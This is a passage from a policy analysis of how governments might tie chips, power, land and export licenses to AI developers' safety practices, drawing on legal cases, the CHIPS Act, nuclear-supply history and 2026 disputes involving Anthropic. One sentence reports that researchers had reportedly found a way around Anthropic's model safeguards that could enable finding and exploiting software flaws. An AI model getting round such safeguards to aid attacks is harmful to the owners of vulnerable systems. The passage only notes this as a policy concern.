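| Enforcement | Withholding, revoking or reclaiming the benefit | Fines, court orders and bans on release |
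| Adaptability | New terms in the next deal | Slow, unless Congress lets an agency update the standards |
| Cost | The government gives up something valuable | Companies pay to comply, and taxpayers fund the regulator |
| Accountability | Terms are often confidential | Public text, public comment and appeals |

One advantage of conditions is that when a developer refuses one, officials learn that complying would cost it more than the benefit is worth to it. Direct regulation does not give legislators this information, so they could impose a duty that costs far more than it is worth.

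### Legal limits on conditions

An agency can set conditions only within the powers Congress has given it. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required clear permission from Congress for agency decisions of vast economic and political importance. Security terms in an export license are fairly safe from legal challenge because export law exists partly to protect national security. An agency that used one license to control how a company trained all its models would have a much harder time defending that condition in court.

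Courts may also require a link between the condition and the benefit. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, partly because the condition was related to safe travel. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), it found that threatening to withhold all of a state's Medicaid money, often more than 10% of its budget, was coercion. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes a similar condition that senators proposed in June 2025, which would have denied states certain broadband funds unless they paused their own AI regulation for ten years. The Senate later voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

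Those cases concern states. For private owners, the leading case is *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987). A family wanted to replace a small beach house with a bigger one, and the commission would approve this only if they let the public walk across their beach. Its main concern, though, was that the house would block the view from the road, and the court found no real connection between that concern and the demand. In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), the court added that a demand must be roughly proportional to the harm the project would cause.

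A county that approves a data center could therefore ask for a wider road or a noise barrier, but it would struggle to justify requiring model testing, which has nothing to do with traffic or noise. The *Nollan* test applies to governments that demand property in exchange for land-use permits, so it probably does not apply directly to a federal agency leasing its own land. A clear link would still make the lease term easier to defend.

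The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions also bars the government from using a benefit to make people give up a constitutional right, even if it had no duty to offer the benefit. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a Texas college teacher who said he had lost his job for criticizing the college's governing board.

*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) suggests that a testing duty could survive. The court let Congress deny federal money to universities whose law schools refused military recruiters equal access. The condition regulated what the schools did, and they remained free to criticize the military. Giving CAISI access to a model looks more like admitting a recruiter than adopting the policy against prostitution at issue in the 2013 AIDS funding case. A duty to train a model to express certain political opinions would be closer to the AIDS case.

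Developers could also object that testers would learn trade secrets, which the Constitution protects as property. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) helps the government. Monsanto had to give regulators its research data before it could sell pesticides. The court held that Monsanto could not demand compensation for data it submitted after Congress had made clear how officials might use and disclose it. Monsanto had a stronger claim for data it submitted earlier under a promise of confidentiality. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could exchange for part of the growers' crop.

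A testing duty would be legally safest in a lease or contract for something the developer has no right to, such as federal land. The agency should state the duty, and who will see the results, before the developer signs. A law that only let testers use the model would be easier to defend than one that made every developer hand its weights to the government, which might require compensation.

Direct regulation also raises free-speech questions. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. When officials must approve speech in advance, courts generally expect clear standards, quick decisions and prompt judicial review. The free-speech problem is greatest for open-weight models, which anyone can download. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight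 AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate them.

### Farm payments tied to soil and wetlands

The United States has tied farm payments to environmental protection since 1985. To keep these payments, a farmer who grows crops on highly erodible land must follow an approved plan to limit erosion. A farmer who drains a wetland to plant crops can lose most federal farm benefits. Farmers who take no federal money can ignore both conditions, though other laws may still protect the wetland.

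Erosion fell after the program began. The Agriculture Department's Economic Research Service reported in 2004 that American cropland lost about 1.2 billion fewer tons of soil a year in 1997 than in 1982, a drop of roughly 40%. It attributed at most 295 million tons of that drop, or about a quarter, to the condition, since some farmers would have changed their methods anyway. Much of the rest had other causes, including a separate program that pays farmers to stop planting fragile land.

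Enforcement was much weaker than the rules. In 2003 the Government Accountability Office found that almost half of the department's local conservation offices were not carrying out the provisions as required. Some offices lacked staff, and some employees were uncomfortable policing farmers they were used to helping. Between 1993 and 2001, the department had also waived penalties in about 61% of the cases where its staff had cited farmers for violations, often without adequate justification.

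Suppose a farmer receives $30,000 a year and could earn an extra $8,000 by breaking the rules. If inspectors catch half of all violations and officials waive 61% of the penalties, the farmer has a 0.5 × 0.39 = 19.5% chance of losing the payment. The expected loss is $5,850, so breaking the rules pays. Without waivers, the expected loss would be $15,000. By waiving penalties, an agency can remove most of a condition's deterrent effect even when its inspectors do reasonably good work.

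The same conflict could arise with AI. Energy Department officials who spent a year recruiting a tenant may not want to penalize it, and the Commerce Department both promotes and restricts American exports. Giving enforcement to a different agency would help.

Farm payments also show that a condition weakens as its benefit shrinks. Many payments fall when crop prices rise, which is also when farmers gain most from plowing more land. In 1996 Congress stopped applying the conditions to crop insurance subsidies. It applied them again in 2014, when it abolished about $5 billion a year in direct payments and insurance became a larger part of farm support. If it hadn't, many farmers would have lost much less money by violating the conditions.

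### The CHIPS Act

The CHIPS Act of 2022 offered $39 billion in incentives for building and expanding chip factories in the United States. In return, Congress barred recipients from materially expanding chipmaking in China and a few other countries for ten years. Under rules the Commerce Department issued in 2023, a recipient generally cannot add space or production lines that increase an advanced factory's capacity in those countries by more than 5%, or by more than 10% for existing factories that make older kinds of chips.

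A recipient that breaks the limit may have to repay its entire award. The threat is fairly strong because the government can check compliance by inspecting buildings and equipment, and the largest recipients have American factories and bank accounts. Companies that get more than $150 million in direct funding must also share some of their profits, up to 75% of the award, if a project does much better than they forecast.

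The limit on chipmakers' activity in China applies beyond the subsidized factory, so a condition on federal aid can cover a company's conduct elsewhere if Congress clearly authorizes it. A similar law could require an AI developer that gets federal help with one campus to test all its models. Chipmakers that took no award were not subject to the limit, though export controls still restricted the equipment they could send to China.

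However, the government can negotiate away the conditions that protect it. In August 2025 it agreed to take a stake of roughly 10% in Intel in exchange for grants it had promised but mostly not yet paid. As part of the deal, it dropped the repayment and profit-sharing terms on $2.2 billion that Intel had already received. Congress could prevent this by forbidding agencies to waive the most important conditions.

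### The June 2026 order and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that asked AI developers to cooperate but offered them no chips, land or power in return. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models." Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

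The order disclaims any authority to create a mandatory licensing system. That clause remained after a dispute over an earlier draft, which included a 90-day access period. According to Lawfare, the White House canceled the signing of that draft hours beforehand because technology leaders objected, some of them worried that voluntary review would become mandatory licensing. The administration could not lawfully have required permits without statutory authority, according to Just Security, and the order cites none.

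Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign employees working in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security notify a single company that it needs a license. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a rule against exports that could help military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The government was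 reportedly worried that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards that could let users discover unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

Lawyers doubted that the export rules covered access to Fable. Fable's users receive answers, not the model's weights or source code, and BIS had long treated remote use of software as a service outside its control. The letter also covered every foreigner, while the military intelligence rule covers only particular countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible defense that foreign companies could copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. But giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program does not count as an export under the rules, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the program's source code. The essay concludes that Commerce's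 legal basis was uncertain.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would comply but disputed the government's reasons. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, known flaws, and said other public models could find them too. It also said that the US and British governments and outside testers had helped it test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the danger. Mayer Brown questioned the legal theory but thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services.

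On June 26, Commerce let selected partners use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke those commitments.

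This conditional benefit was unusual because the government took away a right Anthropic already had, to serve foreign customers, and then offered it back with conditions. By contrast, a developer that refuses the Energy Department's terms for leasing land is no worse off than before. In the earlier notation, Commerce cut *O*, the value of Anthropic's outside option, rather than raising *V*, the value of access. Whether a company faces an offer or a penalty depends on what it could do before officials became involved.

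*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, sets out the argument more fully. Officials now decide which standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can use them, although no single step created a license. On June 26, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It agreed voluntarily, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI reportedly got approval for a broad launch in July.

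Conner's description fits the largest American developers reasonably well, because a company has little real choice if it expects the government to shut down a product when it refuses. Developers could reply that they welcomed much of what the government asked of them. OpenAI promised to comply with the June order within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the order's balance. There is also no published rule that requires approval for every model.

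The arrangement also lacks protections that usually come with licensing. The administration decided not to publish the finished framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell what standard a model must meet. The head of BIS said at a congressional hearing in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). By contrast, four departments had to agree before a foreign data center could become a validated end user.

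CAISI's independence is also in question. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there were asked to report informally to a White House office. If political staff could influence test results, a developer might lose access to customers for reasons unrelated to safety.

Coverage is also incomplete. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) notes that the framework leaves out open models and depends on cooperation, so it does little about Chinese developers.

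In December the White House added deadlines to a separate, nonbinding accord with AI companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Congress could not have passed a law that quickly, but the accord does not legally require companies to keep their auditors or act on the findings.

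### The three proposals in Congress

In a June statement, Anthropic supported a legal power to block unsafe releases, provided the process was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Three proposals before Congress would create such a power, though none was law as of early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would also set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and establish evaluations for advanced models. None would override stronger state laws.

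| Proposal | Testing and standards | Power over releases | Gap in conditional access it would help close |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent organizations test; no binding federal safety standards | Government can block a dangerous model | Developers that need no federal benefit escape evaluation |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent organizations test | Developers need approval before each release | Officials control releases without a clear legal process |
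| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators work inside companies; models must meet government standards | Commerce Secretary can block a release | Testing terms rarely set a minimum standard or cover models used only inside the company |

The FRONTIER Act would leave developers the most freedom. The original July 2026 version had Republican sponsors and would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to Policy Gradients. Trahan's revision drops that override, but her former Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, had not formally joined it by early December. The bill would make evaluation harder to avoid, but without binding standards, a tested developer could still have no fixed safety level to meet.

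The MONITOR Act would turn the administration's informal control over releases into an open licensing system. Developers would know that they needed approval and who could grant it. The main risk is delay. If approval took a month longer than a developer's own preparations, the developer of a model earning $500 million a month would lose that much revenue. Congress would therefore need to give the regulator enough testers and a firm deadline.

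The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before public release, which matters because a company could use a powerful model for its own research for months without releasing it. The act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. A developer would have reason to keep working on safety after it had its chips and power, since it could be sued at any time. CAISI could also require companies to limit the growth of their models' capabilities.

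Most of the act's measures would not start until 18 months after passage, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress passed the act in July 2027, most developers would not face the new standards until January 2029.

All three proposals would work better than conditional benefits against an American developer that has its own land and power and refuses the conditions. They would do less about smuggled chips or a Chinese company training models in China. Export licenses remain the better tool for foreign data centers, where fines are hard to collect.

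### Law as the minimum

Congress could set a legal minimum and offer benefits to developers that exceed it. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and a coalition of other advocacy groups urged senators to adopt binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits as a minimum that states could exceed. Under a similar division, the law might require testing before release and protection of model weights at RAND's SL3 level, while developers that reached SL4 or gave auditors more access would get faster access to power or longer leases.

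A legal minimum also lets the government secure a more expensive security program with the same benefit. The campus in the earlier example gains $1.5 billion if federal power arrives three months before private power, so its developer would refuse a $2 billion security program. If a law already required $1.2 billion of that program wherever the developer built, it would have to spend that money anyway, and accepting the government's offer would add only $800 million to its costs. It would accept, for a net gain of $700 million.

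Conditions could impose some security and safety requirements before a law takes effect. An agency that signed a lease in 2027 could include testing terms, and legislators could learn from the results which tests take too long or miss obvious dangers. The lease should state that later legal requirements will also apply, or the tenant might argue that its contract protects it from them.

Combining conditional benefits with direct regulation is politically risky because companies may cite their voluntary commitments as a reason not to legislate. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* supports quick executive measures but warns that a later administration could undo them just as easily. Congress could reduce the risk of reversal by putting minimum requirements in statute and barring agencies from waiving them.

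## Rewarding safety-coalition members without serving industrial policy

Governments that want to reward developers for exceeding a legal minimum need a rule for who qualifies. They could give priority for power, land or export licenses to members of a safety coalition, to any developer that meets the coalition's standard, or to developers that an independent body certifies. The choice affects who takes part and how easily officials or established companies can steer the benefits to favored firms.

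### Who decides which developers qualify

Rewarding membership is the simplest option because officials only need a list of members. It also puts the most pressure on holdouts, since even a company with excellent safety practices would have to join to qualify. But members control admission, and they may not want to share a scarce benefit.

In the earlier example of five developers, each developer's restraint is worth 4 to each of the others. Suppose four have joined and split priority power worth 40, or 10 each. If the fifth joins, each existing member's share falls to 8, but each gains 4 from the newcomer's restraint, so each is 2 better off overall. Suppose instead that the applicant is a start-up with much weaker models, whose restraint is worth only 0.5 to each member. With equal shares, admitting it would leave each member 1.5 worse off. The members would have a reason to keep it out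 even if its security and testing were as good as theirs.

An open standard removes that veto. A developer that follows the same practices without joining does as much for safety as a member, so it should get the same access. But the members could still write a standard that suits them. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against a proposal to allow plastic conduit in its model electrical code, and the proposal failed by four votes.

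Fixed costs can also keep small companies out. The yearly checks described earlier, which cost $2.4 million for one data center, would take 12% of a start-up's $20 million budget. Basing tests and fees on a model's capabilities would reduce this problem.

An independent certifier takes the decision away from competitors, but it needs expert staff, steady funding and protection from political pressure. In the United States, CAISI has the mandate closest to this role. Reported White House influence over CAISI is a reason to have several accredited certifiers or a right of appeal.

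| What earns access | Holdout | Small entrant | Foreign developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition membership | Must join, even if its practices are already good | Members can keep it out | Needs the members' approval, and probably Washington's |
| Meeting the coalition's standard | Must change its practices but need not join | Can qualify if it can afford the fixed costs | Can qualify if someone trusted can inspect it abroad |
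| Independent certification | Must satisfy a body its competitors don't control | Has the best chance if fees and tests fit its size | Has the best chance if its government admits inspectors |

Certifying developers against an open standard looks best for entrants and foreign developers. The one advantage of membership is that a coalition can agree on joint action, such as a pause that begins only if every leading developer takes part. A certifier could cover this by checking whether a developer has committed to such action and kept its commitment.

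Antitrust law also favors leaving the decision to someone other than the members. Competitors that agree to delay products risk a lawsuit for restraining trade, even if their aim is safety. Courts accept many industry safety standards, but not every use of them. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that an industry association influenced by its competitors had refused to approve its gas burner, and that utilities then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court let the case proceed. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Court held that steel companies had no immunity from antitrust law for packing a standards association's meeting to vote down a competing plastic product.

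A coalition that decided which data centers got power would invite similar suits. The risk is lower if a public agency sets the standard and makes the decisions. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act also gives companies a legal defense when they cooperate under a government-approved agreement for national defense.

### Proposals to certify countries

Some researchers would make chip supply conditional on how a country regulates AI. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organization that would certify countries whose laws meet minimum standards and whose regulators can enforce them. Certified countries would refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting advanced chips to those countries.

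National regulators would license AI companies, large training runs and data centers above a set size, such as 1,000 advanced chips. These data centers could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer. A small country without enough inspectors could ask the organization to monitor its companies.

A country might also have to write the trade restrictions into its own law to earn certification. Governments usually have to find the political will to punish each violator, and each hopes another will do it. Under this proposal the restrictions would apply automatically, and governments would have to act to lift them. Trager and colleagues warn that the system could break down if a few large markets left.

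Certifying countries is an imprecise way to reward developers. It would deny chips to careful companies in uncertified countries and could let careless companies in certified ones keep buying until their regulator noticed. Certification would probably not guarantee access either, because exporting governments could still refuse for other reasons. The method fits foreign data centers better than American developers. BIS used a simpler version when it asked VEU applicants' governments for assurances.

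*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a bargain led by the United States and its democratic allies, which contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with other members, and coordinate to keep dangerous systems away from nonmembers. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier chips and software.

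The shared benefits could include cash, subsidized use of AI models and dedicated computing capacity. They would compensate poorer countries for accepting the rules, but a government might collect chips and model weights and then leave the coalition, another example of the obsolescing bargain. Access to a model on servers in another member country would be a safer benefit than hardware because it is easier to withdraw.

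O'Keefe also expects governments to be tempted to go easy on the domestic companies they most want to succeed. Inspections by an international body and reviews by other members would make this harder to hide. A bigger threat is that China could make enough advanced chips to supply countries that refused the terms. The arrangement would then need China as a member.

### What climate clubs add

Economists have studied the free-rider problem most closely in climate policy, where each country pays to cut its own emissions and the whole world benefits. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) models a club whose members all put at least a minimum price on carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from nonmembers.

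The model divides the world into 15 regions, each acting in its own interest, and tests 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. Without a tariff, no region joins. The Kyoto Protocol had no such penalty, and when Nordhaus started the model with the countries that had binding targets under it, the coalition collapsed every time.

A small tariff on outsiders' goods can make joining the club worthwhile. Suppose the carbon price is $25 a ton and every other high-income country has joined. The United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining if there were no tariff, but would gain $44.1 billion with a 4% tariff. Joining would then spare it $15.6 billion in losses from other countries' tariffs and bring $36.7 billion in trade benefits from taxing outsiders' goods.

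Those trade benefits could also turn a club into protectionism. Avoiding the penalty would be enough to make joining worthwhile, with a net gain of $7.4 billion, but members do much better when there are still outsiders to tax. Similarly, a power line reserved for coalition members would speed up their own campuses and delay their competitors', so they might prefer that some competitors never qualify.

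The club also works much better for modest targets than for ambitious ones:

| Minimum carbon price per ton | Result |
|---|---|
| $12.50 or $25 | Every region joins with a tariff of about 2% or more |
| $50 | The club achieves over 90% of the possible gains with a tariff of 5% or more |
| $100 | Few regions join, except at the highest tariffs |

At medium tariffs, a $100 target produces a lower average carbon price than a $50 target because most regions accept the tariff and stay out. The cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the target, but the tariff stays the same.

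A safety coalition could have the same problem. If the coalition in the five-developer example doubled its demands, each developer's restraint might be worth 8 to everyone instead of 4. If the cost of joining rose with the square of the demands, as in Nordhaus's simplest equations, that cost would rise from 10 to 40, and the club benefit would have to exceed 32 instead of 6. A faster grid connection might persuade a developer to protect its weights better but be far too small a benefit to make it delay a profitable model for a year.

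Later research supports the general idea but suggests that the design matters. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) estimates that adding the best possible carbon border taxes to existing tariffs would achieve only 3.4% of the emissions reduction possible under ideal worldwide carbon pricing. A club that used border taxes to penalize countries for not joining would achieve 33% to 68%, depending on whether the European Union started it alone, with the United States, or with both the United States and China. A safety coalition would likewise have more influence if it began with several of the largest developers.

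These are models, not records of clubs that worked. Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate and warned that the plan could damage the world trading system. Companies also differ from countries because Congress can directly regulate an American company that refuses to join, while there is no world government to regulate a country that refuses.

### Nuclear supply in return for inspections

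Civilian nuclear power offers a historical test. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology. Supplier countries then sold or donated reactors, fuel and training, and recipients promised to use them peacefully. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, later inspected many of the facilities. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of all their nuclear material.

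India shows how the exchange can fail. Canada supplied a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. Both did so in return for promises of peaceful use, without international inspections. India used plutonium from that reactor in its 1974 nuclear test, which it called a peaceful explosion.

In *Atomic Assistance* (2012), Matthew Fuhrmann found more broadly that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programs, especially if they faced military threats. Christoph Bluth and other scholars had disputed an earlier version of this finding in 2010. Cause and effect are hard to separate because a government that already wants a weapon has an extra reason to ask for civilian help.

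Other evidence points the opposite way. In the mid-1970s South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have extracted plutonium for weapons. It canceled the purchase after the United States and Canada threatened its supply of reactors and the United States also called its wider alliance with South Korea into question. In 2017 Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear power programs were not significantly more likely to seek weapons. He argued that such programs make secret weapons work easier to detect and give a country more to lose from sanctions.

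The record suggests that civilian supply can spread dangerous skills, but continuing dependence on suppliers can restrain a country that has them. Reactors regularly need new fuel, which suppliers can withhold. AI chips need no refueling, so a chip supplier's leverage would depend more on future deliveries. Chips also have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, as O'Keefe notes, so denying them to a whole country does more harm.

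Competition between suppliers weakened the terms of reactor sales. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* recounts that American and Soviet companies and agencies both wanted to sell reactors to developing countries, so a buyer could play one against the other. After India's nuclear test, the main suppliers formed a group to agree on common conditions, and in 1992 they decided to require inspections of all a buyer's nuclear facilities.

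The Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception to its export rules for India in 2008, at Washington's urging. India opened its civilian reactors to inspectors but kept its weapons facilities closed. Supporters argued that some inspections were better than none, while critics replied that India had gained the benefits of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without signing it. India got access to nuclear trade without meeting the published standard because powerful suppliers wanted a closer partnership with it.

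### Four tests of an access program

Similar exceptions could turn an AI safety program into ordinary industrial policy. Four questions help to tell the two apart:

- Would officials refuse a favored domestic firm that failed the safety standard?
- Would they accept a less favored firm that met it?
- Does better practice earn more access?
- Are the criteria and decisions public?

China's power discounts for data centers with domestic chips clearly serve industrial policy, since a site that uses foreign chips can't qualify, whatever its safety practices. The American programs are more mixed.

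| Program | Refuses a favored firm that fails? | Accepts a less favored firm that passes? | Rewards better practice? | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center VEU (2024) | Probably, since any of four departments could object | Only if its government gave assurances | Not under the published rule | Criteria and approved names, but not necessarily each site's conditions |
| UAE list (2026) | No security standard for chip access | No guarantee | No | Names, but not the reasons for them |
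| Biden's land order (2025) | Uncertain | Better chance, through an open competition | Partly, since it could help win a site | Criteria, but not their weights |
| Trump's data center order (2025) | No safety standard | Yes, if its project is large enough, whatever its safety practices | No | Size thresholds, but officials can also designate projects |

As written, the VEU program does best, but no data center approval is known, so nobody can tell how officials would have treated a favored company. The program also set a threshold, so an operator that went well beyond the security requirements had no published right to more chips than one that barely met them.

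The Federal Register text gives no reasons for including the companies on the UAE list, so a company left off it cannot tell whether it should improve its security, build closer ties with Washington or simply apply.

Biden's order did the most for less favored firms. The order, published in the Federal Register, required officials to choose at least one proposal from a group of small or medium-sized organizations, if a qualified group applied, and to help such groups prepare their proposals. Officials also had to consult the Attorney General about how their choices would affect competition among AI companies.

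The order's unranked criteria were its weak point. If security had counted for 20% of an applicant's score and everything else for 80%, a favored company with 30 points out of 100 for security and 95 for the rest would have scored 82. A competitor with 90 for security and 75 for the rest would have scored 78. A minimum security score of 60 would have forced officials to reject the favored company before comparing anything else.

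### Can safety be separated from other aims?

Officials might reply that security is inseparable from alliances and industry. A chip is more likely to stay out of Chinese hands in a country that cooperates with American investigators. Domestic chip factories reduce the risk that a war over Taiwan will stop production. Even a neutral security standard would tend to favor allies, because their governments are more willing to share intelligence and admit inspectors.

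Policy proposals often combine these aims. A Carnegie Endowment (2024) article describes a "strategy of control" that would keep the most advanced AI within a small club of American allies. The think tank CNAS (2025) supports secure data centers in the Gulf but also recommends safeguards to keep Saudi Arabia and the UAE from overtaking the United States in computing power. Those safeguards could restrict a Gulf operator that grew too large, even if it followed every rule against theft.

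Mixed aims can also win votes. Few members of Congress would lose an election over model testing, but many care about factories, power bills and competition with China. The nuclear bargain drew support from reactor manufacturers and Cold War strategists as well as people who feared the spread of weapons. A program that served only safety might never pass, or might lose its budget within a few years.

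But the other aims can also survive without the safety terms, as they did when Trump's order replaced Biden's. A workable compromise is to let those aims influence the program's size but not who passes the safety standard. Congress could fund new power lines because they create jobs, then reserve their capacity for certified developers. If more developers qualified than the lines could serve, officials could choose among them by price, local benefits or the strength of their safety practices. They could still exclude a company for a specific security reason, such as control by a hostile government, if they gave that reason and let the company respond.

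### The Defense Department and Anthropic

Officials can also use access to make a developer loosen its own safety limits. The Defense Department's 2026 dispute with Anthropic shows how this could happen, although it concerned military contracts rather than chips, power or land.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that draws on the court's opinion, gives a chronology of Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept the language, but it refused.

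On March 3 Hegseth formally found that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. President Trump separately banned the company across the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with it.

The department made a serious argument that a military needs to know the model it relies on will work during an operation, and it worried that Anthropic's restrictions might make the model stop. Anthropic replied that AI was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance would violate Americans' rights. The department could have bought from another company, but by labeling Anthropic a risk, it also kept contractors from using Claude in the department's systems.

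Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the courts reached different conclusions. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation." Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

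A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority considered the department's decision reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim. Anthropic says the March designation cost it billions of dollars in business.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling would give him "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed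 pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Whichever side wins, a developer must now consider that limits it adopts for safety could lose it government business. If the same officials also controlled its power supply or land, they could threaten much more. That would weaken a safety coalition, because its members would have to ask whether promising to restrict dangerous uses might count against them. BIS gave no reasons, so Anthropic's absence from the UAE list does not show that this has already happened, but a company in its position could reasonably wonder whether it has.

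Congress could reduce the risk by forbidding agencies to deny a developer chips, power or land because its limits are stricter than the standard requires. The Defense Department could still refuse to buy a model that did not meet its needs. An agency that wanted to exclude a developer from an access program would have to identify the requirement the developer had failed, give it time to respond and defend the decision before a judge.
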